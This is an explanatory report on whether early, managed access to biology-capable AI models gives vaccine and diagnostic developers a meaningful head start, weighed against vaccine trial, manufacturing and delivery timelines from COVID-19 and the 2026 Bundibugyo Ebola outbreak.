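# Limits of defender head starts in biosecurity when countermeasures take longer than pathogen design

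## What is a defender head start in biosecurity, and who has been given one?

In biosecurity, a defender head start is the time between defenders gaining an AI capability and attackers gaining it. Some AI companies and research funders try to create one by giving vaccine developers, makers of diagnostic tests and disease-surveillance teams access to powerful AI for biology before the public gets it, or with fewer restrictions. They hope that better defences will exist by the time attackers have comparable help.

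A vaccine candidate can take days to design but far longer to test, manufacture and deliver. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is an international organisation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. Its *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design* describes new H5N1 bird flu antigens, the parts of a pathogen that a vaccine shows to the immune system, generated by AI models. CEPI expects that having such designs ready will let scientists create a vaccine against a new virus or strain "within days". In the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, caused by the Bundibugyo species of the virus, there were more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths by 13 September, and still no licensed vaccine, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). The bird flu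 figure is a forecast about making a candidate and the Ebola figures record an epidemic, so they don't measure the same thing, but they illustrate the gap between designing a vaccine and having one ready to use.

Countermeasures include the vaccines, drugs, antibodies and diagnostic tests that people use against a disease. Vaccine developers can save time by starting from a platform, a reusable technology such as mRNA or a viral vector (a harmless virus that serves as a carrier), into which they insert a new pathogen's target. CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026) describes a candidate from the Egyptian company Minapharm that uses a weakened virus similar to the one in a licensed smallpox and mpox vaccine. When CEPI announced funding for it in late August, the candidate still had to go through preclinical development before it could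 be given to people.

After design, a developer grows the seed stock from which a factory will make the vaccine and runs preclinical tests, according to *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* by Gavi, the alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines. Trials in people follow. Phase 1 tests safety, Phase 2 tests immune response and dose, and Phase 3 tests whether the product prevents or treats disease. Then someone has to deliver the doses, which can be difficult even when the platform allows quick design. Conventional mRNA vaccines, for example, need ultra-cold storage, so CEPI is paying for trials of a freezer-free version, according to its announcement *India ramps up Disease X preparedness with $8.9 million funding boost* (2026). CEPI leads the 100 Days Mission, the international goal of having diagnostics, therapeutics and vaccines ready for scale-up within 100 days of identifying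 a pandemic threat.

A biological AI tool is a model built for biological data or tasks, such as designing proteins, whereas a general language model can write or reason about any subject, including biology. Managed access means letting only vetted users work with a tool, under conditions and with monitoring. OpenAI calls its version trusted access.

### The idea came from cybersecurity

Policy researchers developed the case for favouring defenders in cybersecurity, where they call it differential access. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), offers developers three approaches. They can promote lower-risk capabilities for wide adoption by defenders, control the distribution of medium-risk ones so that certain defenders come first, and limit the riskiest to a few selected defenders. Defenders get some access under all three approaches, and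 the restrictions tighten as the AI becomes more powerful. Anthropic has since put the strictest approach into practice. In June 2026 it released its Mythos 5 model at first only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

A head start of a few weeks can help a software company a lot, but it does little for a vaccine maker that spends those weeks waiting for a trial to recruit volunteers. A software company can often send a tested fix to every customer the same day, without having to manufacture each copy or test it on thousands of people. Even so, a lead in software doesn't guarantee protection, because owners may install the fix late and some machines are hard to update at all. OpenAI accepts the physical constraint on biology in its biodefence plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence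 Age* (2026), which says that "Biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing, clinics and trust.

### GPT-Rosalind: what vetted users get

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026. It is a language model with further training for biology and drug discovery, which places it somewhere between a general model and a biological AI tool. At first, only qualified business customers in the United States could use it. OpenAI was working with organisations including the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 10 to 15 years for a drug to go from target discovery to approval in the United States. OpenAI argued that gains at the earliest stages compound later on, because researchers choose better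 targets and run better experiments. This is a reason to expect better drug candidates, but not particularly shorter trials or faster manufacturing.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a version that followed in June, shows most clearly how managed access works day to day. OpenAI trained this version not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, unlike the ordinary GPT-5.5 on which it is based. It also left out the automated monitors that block potentially unsafe answers in real time on its more widely distributed models. The model is still trained to refuse requests that would help someone make a biological weapon, but the main safeguard is the choice of customer. Before granting access, OpenAI reviews an applicant's mission, intended use of the model, research governance and ability to control who logs in. Applicants outside government also go through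 business verification, which makes it harder for a front company to gain access. Approved organisations must limit the model to staff who need it and guard against misuse by insiders. OpenAI then monitors for suspicious use with automated classifiers and, in some cases, specialist review, and can narrow or revoke access.

How much more can an approved user do than a member of the public? OpenAI gave some figures in OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, using tests that it designed itself:

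| Test | What it measures | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Turning molecules into useful drugs | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| GeneBench | Long analyses of genomic data | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| LabWorkBench | Linking changes in a lab protocol to the outcome | 63.2% | 55.8% |

The first two margins are small. The specialised model also did worse than GPT-5.5 on an evaluation of virology troubleshooting. OpenAI had not trained it specifically on virology, which is surprising for a model intended for vaccine developers. OpenAI rates both models "High" for biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. So vetted users' advantage seems to come more from fewer restrictions on the model's answers than from greater capability. That advantage lasts only while the restrictions on public models hold and no other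 developer releases an equally capable model without them.

Access has also widened quickly. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide in June, and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk was among the new users. In September the company took the model out of research preview. On 15 October it added sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories, as described in OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, and on 30 October it published a safety document for the next version, the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). Most of these users do ordinary medical research, which may well yield countermeasures, but a programme for drug companies and universities in general is less targeted than a head start reserved for epidemic defence.

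### Rosalind Biodefense and the June action plan

OpenAI began the part of this effort aimed specifically at defence on 29 May 2026. Its Rosalind Biodefense programme, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted developers who build tools for epidemic modelling, early detection, screening and similar work. On the same day, OpenAI extended access to selected US government and allied teams with public-health or biodefence missions, for tasks such as early warning, outbreak planning and developing countermeasures.

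The announcement named three institutions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, combines AI with supercomputing, simulation and laboratory tests to design and evaluate possible countermeasures. Shankar Sundaram, who directs its Bioresilience Incubator, said the collaboration was examining how AI could help scientists interpret data and identify stronger candidates. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to build GPT-Rosalind into a protein-engineering platform that screens mutant enzymes, both for treatments and for characterising emerging threats. OpenAI said only that it was extending access to the third institution, CEPI, whose 100 Days Mission covers vaccines for threats including the current Ebola outbreak. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, reported that CEPI was applying the model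 to that mission, including against Bundibugyo. Neither account describes a vaccine that the model helped to design.

OpenAI itself set the terms of this access and decided who counts as a defender. A little over a week earlier, Buntz noted, President Trump had postponed an executive order under which the government would have vetted the most capable models before companies released them. OpenAI did brief the White House and several federal agencies on its approach.

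In June the company turned the programme into a longer agenda, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*. Its stated aim is a head start in almost exactly the sense used here: OpenAI and its vetted partners are to develop the best defensive tools they can "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm". The plan has five parts:

1. Give trusted defenders access to advanced models, with monitoring and the power to withdraw it.
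2. Speed up research on countermeasures, on projects where expert partners can check the model's output.
3. Build early-warning systems that combine genetic sequencing with clinical, environmental and other data.
4. Strengthen diagnostics, planning and response, including protection that does not depend on medicine, such as respirators and cleaner air.
5. Measure both the benefits to defenders and the risk of misuse.

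The plan rules out dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. It contains no deadlines or numerical targets, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI is on course to be ready "before" anyone. OpenAI offers models, evidence and support, but leaves most of the slow work to others. It asks governments to pay for testing facilities, modernise procurement, and support manufacturing and surge capacity. This is reasonable for a software company, but it makes the head start depend on public money. According to Buntz, the US budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut $356 million from the federal preparedness agency and end its hospital preparedness programme, but spare work on countermeasures and the national stockpile.

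By early December 2026, there appeared to be no published results from the three named partners' work with GPT-Rosalind, either a countermeasure or a measurement of time saved. Six months is short for laboratory science, so the lack of published results is weak evidence of failure. Still, evidence of what OpenAI's models can do for biodefence has to come from work outside the programme for now.

In February, before the launch, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that an automated laboratory directed by GPT-5 had cut the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells, by about 40%. Buntz called this OpenAI's most concrete public laboratory result to that date, but said it measured the whole setup, including robots and human sample preparation, more than the model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads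 in 32 Minutes* (2026) reports that in October nearly 2,000 GPT-Rosalind agents analyzed data from 1,947 gene disruptions in mouse brains in 32 minutes. As with vaccines, though on a smaller scale, the analysis was quick but the explanations the agents proposed still need laboratory tests.

The most relevant finding came on 24 November, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence, across five targets, that proteins designed by the models bound as intended. Binding is the starting point for many antibodies and diagnostic tests, so the result is directly relevant to countermeasures, though a protein that binds in a laboratory is a long way from a treatment. The designs came from OpenAI's general GPT-6 models, not from Rosalind Biodefense. The finding therefore supports the view that AI can help with design, but it is not evidence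 that a reserved programme has put defenders ahead.

### CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine

CEPI is also planning its own system, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, which CEPI's *Artificial intelligence* likens to "a kind of ChatGPT for vaccine developers". CEPI's *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness* describes a plan to bring scattered data into one secure platform: genetic surveillance, epidemic models, vaccine design tools, preclinical and clinical results, safety monitoring and regulatory submissions. AI agents would plan and carry out tasks across these. The system would do more than help design vaccines, and a developer might gain as much from faster paperwork or a better trial site as from a better antigen.

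Descriptions of the engine can make it sound more finished than it is. The World Economic Forum (2026) described the platform in the present tense when it announced in January that it would collaborate with CEPI on the project. *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, a later account by Carter and Olsen, who are working on the engine, states that technical development "is just beginning". The engine therefore has no results of its own, and it did not produce the bird flu antigens.

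The access rules are more developed. Carter and Olsen describe a tiered system in which tools and datasets with greater potential for misuse require stricter checks on anyone who wants access. The same tiers will protect human genome data, clinical records and companies' proprietary designs, and users who need the full range of tools and data will sign legal agreements with CEPI. Other safeguards would include cybersecurity, limits on what the models can do, and possibly an AI agent that monitors the system and flags risks. CEPI is developing these measures with Sentinel Bio, a philanthropy, and has asked the research organisation RAND to identify ways someone could misuse the engine. Carter and Olsen found no established best practice for biosecurity in biological AI tools.

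CEPI has a vetting problem that hardly arises for a company selling to pharmaceutical firms. Its engine has to serve responsible users anywhere in the world, above all during an emergency, and the next outbreak may start in a country whose laboratories have no existing relationship with CEPI. Strict vetting keeps attackers out but can also delay those laboratories, which shortens the head start. Carter and Olsen propose setting clear, objective criteria for each tier in advance. Participants in expert meetings, including a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, also wanted decisions about who counts as trusted to take account of local context, under representative and transparent governance. CEPI has not finished working out that governance.

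### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same general model, one for the public and one for vetted users. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations with beneficial projects in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

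Anthropic released Mythos 5 to cyber defenders in June. Life scientists were included by September, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) described safeguards that would support work in both fields. The practical gain for a vaccine researcher is probably fewer interruptions. The first Fable's safeguards passed queries on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that these safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

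Anthropic's promise is narrower than OpenAI's. It offers a more permissive model to biomedical researchers in general, so a cancer laboratory can apply as well as a vaccine developer. In the November release, Anthropic does not present Mythos as a plan to get countermeasures ready before attackers catch up. In June it wrote that its models were already speeding up the development of new therapeutics, but this is a broad claim about medicine from the company that sells the models. By early December, Mythos 5.2 had been available for less than four weeks, too little time for a countermeasure to produce trial results.

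Fable and Mythos are the same model, so the public already has access to the system that the vetted researchers use, but with safeguards. The researchers' lead depends entirely on those safeguards working, and an attacker who got past them would have the capability immediately.

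## How long does it take to get from a new pathogen to protected people?

The value of a head start depends on the defenders' response time, from detecting an outbreak to protecting enough people to change its course. The fastest development of a vaccine against a new disease was for COVID-19. The United Kingdom authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence became public on 11 January, according to CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022). The previous record was almost 1,800 days, for a mumps vaccine in the 1960s, according to CEPI's *Developing pandemic-busting vaccines in 100 days*. The 326 days cover only development, not the weeks before anyone had the sequence or the long wait for doses in poorer countries afterwards.

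### Detection and design

Someone first has to notice that patients have an unusual illness, and then a laboratory has to identify the cause. For COVID-19 this took about 20 days, from the unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan in December 2019 to the publication of the genome, according to the Pandemic Preparedness Partnership's *100 Days Mission to respond to future pandemic threats* (2021). It can take much longer where few people are trained to monitor infections in humans and animals. CEPI warns that governments may also hold back an alert because they fear that other countries will close their borders.

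Design was the quickest stage. Moderna finalised its vaccine design on 13 January 2020, two days after the virus's genetic sequence came out, according to the fact-checking network Gigafact. Earlier research on the related coronaviruses SARS and MERS had shown which protein to target and how to hold it in a stable shape. Moderna received its US authorisation 342 days after the sequence came out, so an AI that produced the same design instantly would have saved two of those days. Without such prior knowledge, design can be the hardest stage. CEPI cites HIV as evidence that vaccine developers may struggle to target some future pandemic pathogens.

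### Animal tests and the first trial doses

Before a trial can start, the developer needs a batch that meets the standard for human use, and laboratory tests to check its quality and measure the immune response. Researchers also look for harmful effects in animals. These steps generally took COVID-19 developers 9 to 14 weeks. Moderna shipped its first trial doses on 24 February 2020, 42 days after choosing its vaccine sequence. CEPI counts the 42 days from the release of the virus's genome, two days earlier. Duke-NUS's *Clinical trial volunteer receives world's first dose of a SARS-CoV-2 vaccine* (2020) reports that the first volunteer received an injection in Seattle on 16 March.

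During COVID-19, regulators allowed developers to run animal studies and human trials at the same time when safety data already existed from earlier vaccines on the same platform.

The time needed to make a first batch depends heavily on the platform. BioNTech made its first experimental batches within a week, instead of the usual several months, because it could adapt a facility built for cancer treatments. CEPI thinks developers should generally be able to make and validate a first mRNA batch within five weeks. Viral vectors are slower. Oxford researchers have suggested improvements that could cut manufacturing for their vector platform to 45 days, but the industry publication PDA Letter describes that work as unpublished.

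### Trials in people

Moderna ran Phase 1 and Phase 2 separately and took 19 weeks from the first injection to the start of Phase 3. Pfizer and BioNTech tested several candidates and doses at once and took 13 weeks. Better organisation can shorten this stage, but there is a biological minimum. A full immune response usually takes 14 to 21 days to appear, and a two-dose vaccine adds the gap between doses, which CEPI assumes to be 28 days.

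An efficacy trial takes longer because researchers have to wait for volunteers to catch the disease. Moderna's Phase 3 trial divided 30,420 people equally between the vaccine and a placebo. Symptomatic COVID-19 developed in 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, according to *COVID-19*, a review of the virus's variants, vaccines and drugs. Because the groups were the same size, the vaccine's efficacy was roughly 1 − 11/185, or 94%. Even during a pandemic, only about 1.2% of the placebo group fell ill. If the disease had been ten times rarer, the trial would have needed roughly ten times as many volunteers, or ten times as long, to produce the same number of cases.

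Efficacy trials are therefore quickest when an outbreak is at its worst. Phase 3 trials usually take 26 to 48 months, but those for the first COVID-19 vaccines approved by strict regulators took about four months. To find enough infections, AstraZeneca held late-stage trials in South Africa and Brazil while cases were low in the Northern Hemisphere. Pfizer had enrolled 30,000 people by day 54 of its study, helped by a long-standing partnership with a company that runs trials.

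### Authorisation

Filing, review and approval normally take about 12 months. For the first COVID-19 vaccines, these steps took less than a month, partly because regulators read results as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete file. Pfizer also finished cleaning its final dataset, which typically takes three to six weeks, within 22 hours of the last entries.

The World Health Organization (WHO) had declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), its formal emergency declaration, on 30 January 2020. The G7 Chief Scientific Advisers' *100 Days Mission First Implementation Report* (2021) dates the first efficacy results to day 284 after that, which was 9 November. With CEPI's dates for the other steps, the 326 days for Pfizer-BioNTech divide as follows:

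| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence published to first volunteer dosed | 11 January to 23 April | 103 |
| Phase 1/2, up to the start of the efficacy trial | 23 April to 27 July | 95 |
| Efficacy trial, up to the first results | 27 July to 9 November | 105 |
| Results to UK authorisation | 9 November to 2 December | 23 |

Trials took 200 of the 326 days. The total would have been far longer if companies had kept their usual pauses between stages. CEPI estimates that developers cut about 12 months of handovers and committee reviews to less than three weeks, for example by letting teams decide whether to proceed before all the data were in. They could take this risk because governments and other funders had committed unprecedented sums to work that might fail.

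### Making and delivering the doses

Manufacturers can start mass production before trials show whether a product works, if someone accepts the risk of having to throw the doses away. This is called at-risk manufacturing. AstraZeneca signed its first manufacturing agreements in April 2020 and began commercial-scale production in early summer, while Phase 2 trials were still running.

Some countries got doses soon after authorisation, but there were not enough for everyone. WHO, Gavi, CEPI and the UN children's agency UNICEF ran COVAX, a scheme to secure fair access to COVID-19 vaccines. It aimed to supply enough doses for the most vulnerable 20% of each country's population. Its fund for poorer countries launched 126 days after the emergency declaration and struggled to compete with rich countries that were already buying. Export bans and production problems held it back further. COVAX had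 delivered more than 1.84 billion doses to 146 countries by the time CEPI published its report in 2022, but the poorest countries had received vaccines later than wealthier ones.

According to the G7 Chief Scientific Advisers, it took until day 538, 231 days after the first UK authorisation, to reach even an agreement with the South African manufacturer Biovac to supply doses for Africa. Nine weeks later, the United States authorised booster doses. The delay in Africa was partly because the continent imported 99% of its vaccines until 2021, so it depended on factories in countries with their own populations to protect.

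After the doses arrive, health workers have to keep them cold, reach people and persuade them to accept a new product. A two-dose vaccine with a 28-day gap takes six or seven weeks from the first injection to the full immune response. More than 1.6 million people had died of COVID-19 before the first vaccine authorisation, and CEPI judges that the pandemic was by then unstoppable.

### The 100 Days Mission

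In February 2021 Boris Johnson, then UK prime minister, asked the G7 countries to find ways to get from discovery to deployment faster. CEPI had already set a 100-day target for vaccines. In June 2021 a group of international experts led by Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, launched the 100 Days Mission with a report that extended the target to diagnostics and drugs. G7 leaders welcomed the plan at their Carbis Bay summit that month, and the G20 later backed it.

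The Pandemic Preparedness Partnership counts its 100 days from WHO's declaration of a PHEIC. CEPI counts from when scientists sequence the pathogen "and/or the need for a vaccine is recognised", according to GloPID-R, a network of research funders. For COVID-19 the choice makes little difference, because the 100 days would have ended on 9 May 2020 by the first count and 20 April by the second. It can matter much more in other outbreaks. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) compares the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, in which WHO declared an emergency 138 days after it received the first reports of cases, with the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak, in which it took 12 days. A vaccine could have met a 100-day target counted from the West African declaration and still have arrived almost eight months after the first reports.

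The Mission's 100-day targets differ by product. By day 100 it wants approved rapid tests for immediate use and a first drug regimen that is authorised and ready to deploy. For vaccines, it aims only for emergency authorisation and readiness for production at scale. The Partnership accepts that work will remain after day 100. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, has called for a second 100 days in which manufacturers and governments would produce and distribute countermeasures widely. A response that met both targets would take about 200 days, but the second target has had much less attention. Melanie Saville of CEPI told Healio (2022) that the benefit of a 100-day vaccine depends on what threshold triggers the response and how long it takes to vaccinate people.

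### How the plan saves time

When CEPI worked out the timetable with the consultancy McKinsey, it first estimated that a single developer matching the best performance seen at each stage during COVID-19 would take 250 to 300 days. Cutting that to 100 days requires a different way of deciding when people can have the vaccine.

| Stage | COVID-19 vaccines | Best practice throughout | 100-day plan |
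|---|---|---|---|
| Making and testing a first candidate | 9–14 weeks | 5–7 weeks | About 30 days |
| Phase 1 and 2 trials | 13–19 weeks | 13–15 weeks | About 60 days, in one expanding trial |
| Efficacy trial | About 16 weeks | About 15 weeks | Not required before first use |
| Filing and review | About 5 weeks | About 3 weeks | About 10 days |
| Total | 326 days at the fastest | 250–300 days | 100 days |

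In the first month, developers would adapt a prototype vaccine for a related virus; the adaptation might take as little as two days. They would run animal studies alongside human trials and start large-scale manufacturing at once. CEPI estimates the parallel manufacturing steps alone could save about two months. In the next 60 days, researchers would test one or two doses in a growing group of volunteers, ideally with a vaccine that needs only one injection. Regulators would have agreed on the trial design and standard of evidence in advance, and would review data as it came in.

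The largest time saving comes from not waiting for the efficacy trial's results. Regulators would authorise the vaccine for the people at highest risk once it had produced a suitable immune response. Evidence that it prevents disease would come later, from continuing trials and from the first people vaccinated. CEPI limits this approach to severe emergencies, where the danger of the disease justifies more uncertainty about the vaccine.

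China authorised Sinopharm's COVID-19 vaccine on 22 July 2020, and Russia authorised Sputnik V on 11 August, both on safety and immune data alone. China's decision came 193 days after the virus's genome sequence was published and 133 days before the UK authorised its first vaccine. CEPI found no evident harm from these early approvals, but none of the strictest regulators did the same. WHO did not list the Sinopharm vaccine for emergency use until May 2021. Dropping the efficacy requirement can therefore save months in countries that accept it, but other countries may still wait for efficacy trial results.

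CEPI's timetable allows about 30 days for making and testing the first candidate, but CEPI estimates that manufacturing the first clinical batches would take five to seven weeks, even with plenty of experience of the platform. Seven weeks would put the whole plan almost three weeks late. The estimates come mainly from interviews with 46 people, half of them from vaccine developers, and CEPI acknowledges that it did not observe the processes directly. Although the Mission's target is 100 days, CEPI concludes that a vaccine could be available anywhere from 100 to more than 300 days after scientists recognise a pandemic pathogen.

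### What has to exist beforehand

CEPI lists five prerequisites: prototype vaccines for the main virus families, trial networks, early signs in the blood that a vaccine is working, factories that can switch over quickly, and surveillance that can characterise a new pathogen. The prototypes are the basis of the viral family approach, which prepares vaccines and data for a whole family of viruses so that work on one member speeds the response to another. Fewer than 30 families are known to cause disease in people, so a library covering the most dangerous ones is feasible. But someone has to pay for many vaccines that may never be used, and knowledge of one virus does not always carry over to another. Even variants of the virus behind COVID-19 differed in how well they escaped the immune response.

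The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, an independent body that tracks the 100 Days Mission, reported in January 2026 that the 100-day target is "not yet achievable in many areas" (*100 Days Mission Implementation Report*, 2026). The report's scorecard, made with the research group Impact Global Health, covers 13 priority pathogens. Most candidates are stuck at Phase 1, according to the summary page for the *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0*. The number of active candidates fell when COVID-19 and the two newly added pathogens are excluded. Just one vaccine, a children's version of an existing mpox vaccine, moved into Phase 3.

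Candidates stall partly because researchers need an outbreak to show that a product works. The pandemic made COVID-19 trials quick, but a Phase 2 trial of the drug favipiravir against Ebola ended because the outbreak was fading. When a human efficacy trial isn't feasible, US regulators can sometimes accept evidence from animals. Researchers can also use a correlate of protection, an immune measurement that reliably predicts whether someone is protected. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat found no new use of the animal route in the past year and no newly agreed correlates. This is a serious gap because the 100-day plan relies on immune measurements in place of efficacy results.

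A vaccine that has stopped at Phase 1 can still serve as a prototype, and the G7's scientific advisers recommended taking candidates into early trials to prepare for an outbreak. Pathogens with no prototype to adapt are more worrying. Hantaan virus, which represents the hantavirus family on the scorecard, has no approved test, drug or vaccine, and none in human trials. The Secretariat found seven vaccines and three drugs for it in preclinical work.

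Trial sites and factories are also unevenly spread. Of 429 trials in southern Africa on the scorecard's pathogens between 2020 and 2025, 407 were in South Africa. Kenya hosted 107, but Kenyan institutes led only five of them. Ten manufacturers in six African countries have or could develop the capacity to make vaccines, and five of these manufacturers have signed or begun agreements to receive the technology. Africa recently imported almost all its vaccines, so this is progress, but it falls well short of the standby network that CEPI's plan depends on.

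### Vaccines, drugs and diagnostics compared

Diagnostics came first in 2020. Laboratories had tests within a week of the emergency declaration, and WHO listed an automated one on day 64. The Mission's target is to have a rapid test that people can use outside a laboratory by day 100, but WHO did not list one until day 236, and it published its specification for such a test six days later. Scientists can design a basic test soon after they have a sequence, but developers also need patient samples to validate it, clear rules for approval, and buyers. All three are still weak points. The number of tests in development has fallen sharply, although part of the drop reflects stricter counting. The only late-stage test for Marburg virus was lost when its German developer closed in late 2024. H5N1 bird flu has six approved tests, but no new ones are in late-stage development.

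The first effective COVID-19 drug was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors already used for other conditions. A large British trial showed on day 138 that it reduced deaths in severe cases. Repurposing an old drug avoids the years it takes to develop a new antiviral, but a suitable old drug may not exist. The Secretariat considers drugs the weakest of the three product types. All three MERS drug candidates are now inactive, and Ascletis dropped an mpox drug when it turned to treatments for metabolic disease. The only drugs on the scorecard in Phase 3 were for chikungunya, Ebola and mpox. The Secretariat counted no H5N1 drugs that were approved or in human trials.

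Vaccines took the longest of the three countermeasures in 2020, at 307 days from the emergency declaration, but they are now the best prepared. Ten vaccine candidates entered Phase 1 over the year, six of them for diseases other than COVID-19. A vaccine against Sudan virus, a relative of Bundibugyo, began a Phase 2 trial in Uganda during an outbreak in 2025. H5N1 has 18 approved vaccines, but WHO has prequalified only one, and many poorer countries rely on prequalification. Vaccines have attracted more money than the other two countermeasures, and platforms let developers reuse work on one disease for another. Most drugs on the scorecard are antibodies or small molecules, and researchers usually have to find a new small molecule for each target. This imbalance matters for response time because drugs can help people who are infected before a vaccine is available.

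### Funding cuts

Governments and companies were already spending less on this research before the largest cuts. In the 2024 financial year, funding for COVID-19 products fell by 18%, to $1.5 billion, and funding for the other priority pathogens, excluding the two new ones, fell by 29%. Funding for Ebola research fell by 37%. The Secretariat cautions that the steepest fall, 81% for chikungunya, partly reflects a change in who answered its survey. H5N1 research received about $50 million, similar to what SARS and MERS research received before COVID-19. Funding for platform technologies rose by 21%.

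The US government supplied much of this money, including 86% for Ebola, 97% for Lassa fever, and essentially all of it for Marburg and MERS. In 2025 it withdrew from much of the work. It closed a group of antiviral research centres and Project NextGen, which funded new COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. In August the federal countermeasures agency BARDA ended 22 mRNA projects, which the government valued at $500 million, though that was probably the most the contracts could have paid. Dismantling the US aid agency USAID also put a $150 million commitment to CEPI at risk. The scorecard's funding figures predate these decisions, so the next figures may well be worse.

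Other governments have not filled the gap. The UK plans to cut its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by April 2027 and spend the savings on defence. France and Germany have cut global health research. Some preparedness advocates are looking to defence budgets for funding. In August 2026 Brown University, CEPI and RAND Europe published a study of how defence and health bodies could work together on the Mission, according to Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026).

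In September 2026, Norway pledged $106 million and the UK up to $134 million towards CEPI's plan for 2027 to 2031 (CEPI, 2026). Together, the pledges come to at most $48 million a year over five years, which helps to keep trial sites and prototype vaccines going but does not replace the US programmes. The Secretariat's mandate ends in March 2027, and when it published its January report, no other body had agreed to take over the scorecard.

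## What did the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak show about the 100-day target?

The 100-day deadline for Bundibugyo passed on 25 August 2026 with no approved vaccine or treatment, and no test that health workers could use below the level of a district hospital. Developers had missed the target for vaccines, treatments and tests, although they had moved quickly at first. Two new vaccines were in human trials, and the manufacturer of one had about 620,000 doses in stock. Finding out whether any vaccine worked took longer, and this was still unknown in early December.

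### The test that missed the virus

The first known suspected patient, a health worker, fell ill on 24 April. On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the eastern province of Ituri, where four health workers had died within four days. A laboratory in Kinshasa identified an ebolavirus on 15 May, and the government declared an outbreak the same day. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths, according to WHO (2026). WHO described a "four-week detection gap" between the first symptoms and laboratory confirmation, but the dates it gives are about three weeks apart.

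Part of that delay came from the standard frontline test. Health workers in Ebola outbreaks usually rely on GeneXpert, an automated testing machine that can be used near patients. It detects the Zaire species, which caused the West African epidemic, but not Bundibugyo. The provincial laboratory in Bunia tested 20 samples with it, and all came back negative. Samples then had to be sent to Kinshasa, where a broader genetic test found an ebolavirus in eight of them and sequencing identified the species.

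Tests that could find the virus already existed. *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026), an update from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), describes a kit from Altona Diagnostics that screens for the whole filovirus family, which includes the ebolaviruses and Marburg virus. Reference laboratories had the kit, but it was not readily available closer to the patients. The main failure was therefore in distributing tests rather than developing them. IPPS's *A hundred days into an Ebola outbreak, the world moved fast* argues that a multi-species test would have caught the outbreak from the first sample. That seems right, but such a test would not have prevented the 11-day delay between the first patient's symptoms and the alert. WHO thinks health workers were slow to suspect Ebola, partly because other infections with similar early symptoms were circulating.

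Once laboratories knew what to look for, testing expanded quickly. Daily capacity went from 30 tests to 3,000 in eight weeks, according to IPPS. By day 100, 19 laboratories were testing for the virus, up from two. One kit in use, RADIONE from the Korean company KH Medical, gives a result in about an hour without a conventional laboratory. It still needs a machine, so in practice it has to be run at a district hospital, and poor roads and fighting make it hard to get samples there.

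At day 100 there was still no true point-of-care test, one that health workers could use in a village without a hospital or laboratory. Several companies sold antigen tests, similar to home tests for COVID-19, and said they could detect Bundibugyo, but some based this claim only on computer analysis. Advisers to Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, reviewed the evidence in the first weeks and found no antigen test that met the required standard. Without a point-of-care test, health workers miss cases, so the confirmed counts probably understate the epidemic.

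### The fast steps

WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern on 17 May, 12 days after the alert. WHO's first outbreak report dates the declaration to 16 May, but IPPS (2026) counted from 17 May, which makes 25 August day 100. CEPI activated six networks of laboratories, manufacturers and trial specialists within three days of the declaration (Lurie and Kelland), and issued its first vaccine contracts within two weeks. The contracts went to three long-standing partners with different technologies: the University of Oxford, Moderna and IAVI, a non-profit vaccine developer. Oxford could initially receive up to $8.6 million for preclinical tests and other preparations for a Phase 1 trial (University of Oxford, *Oxford Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate receives CEPI backing*, 2026).

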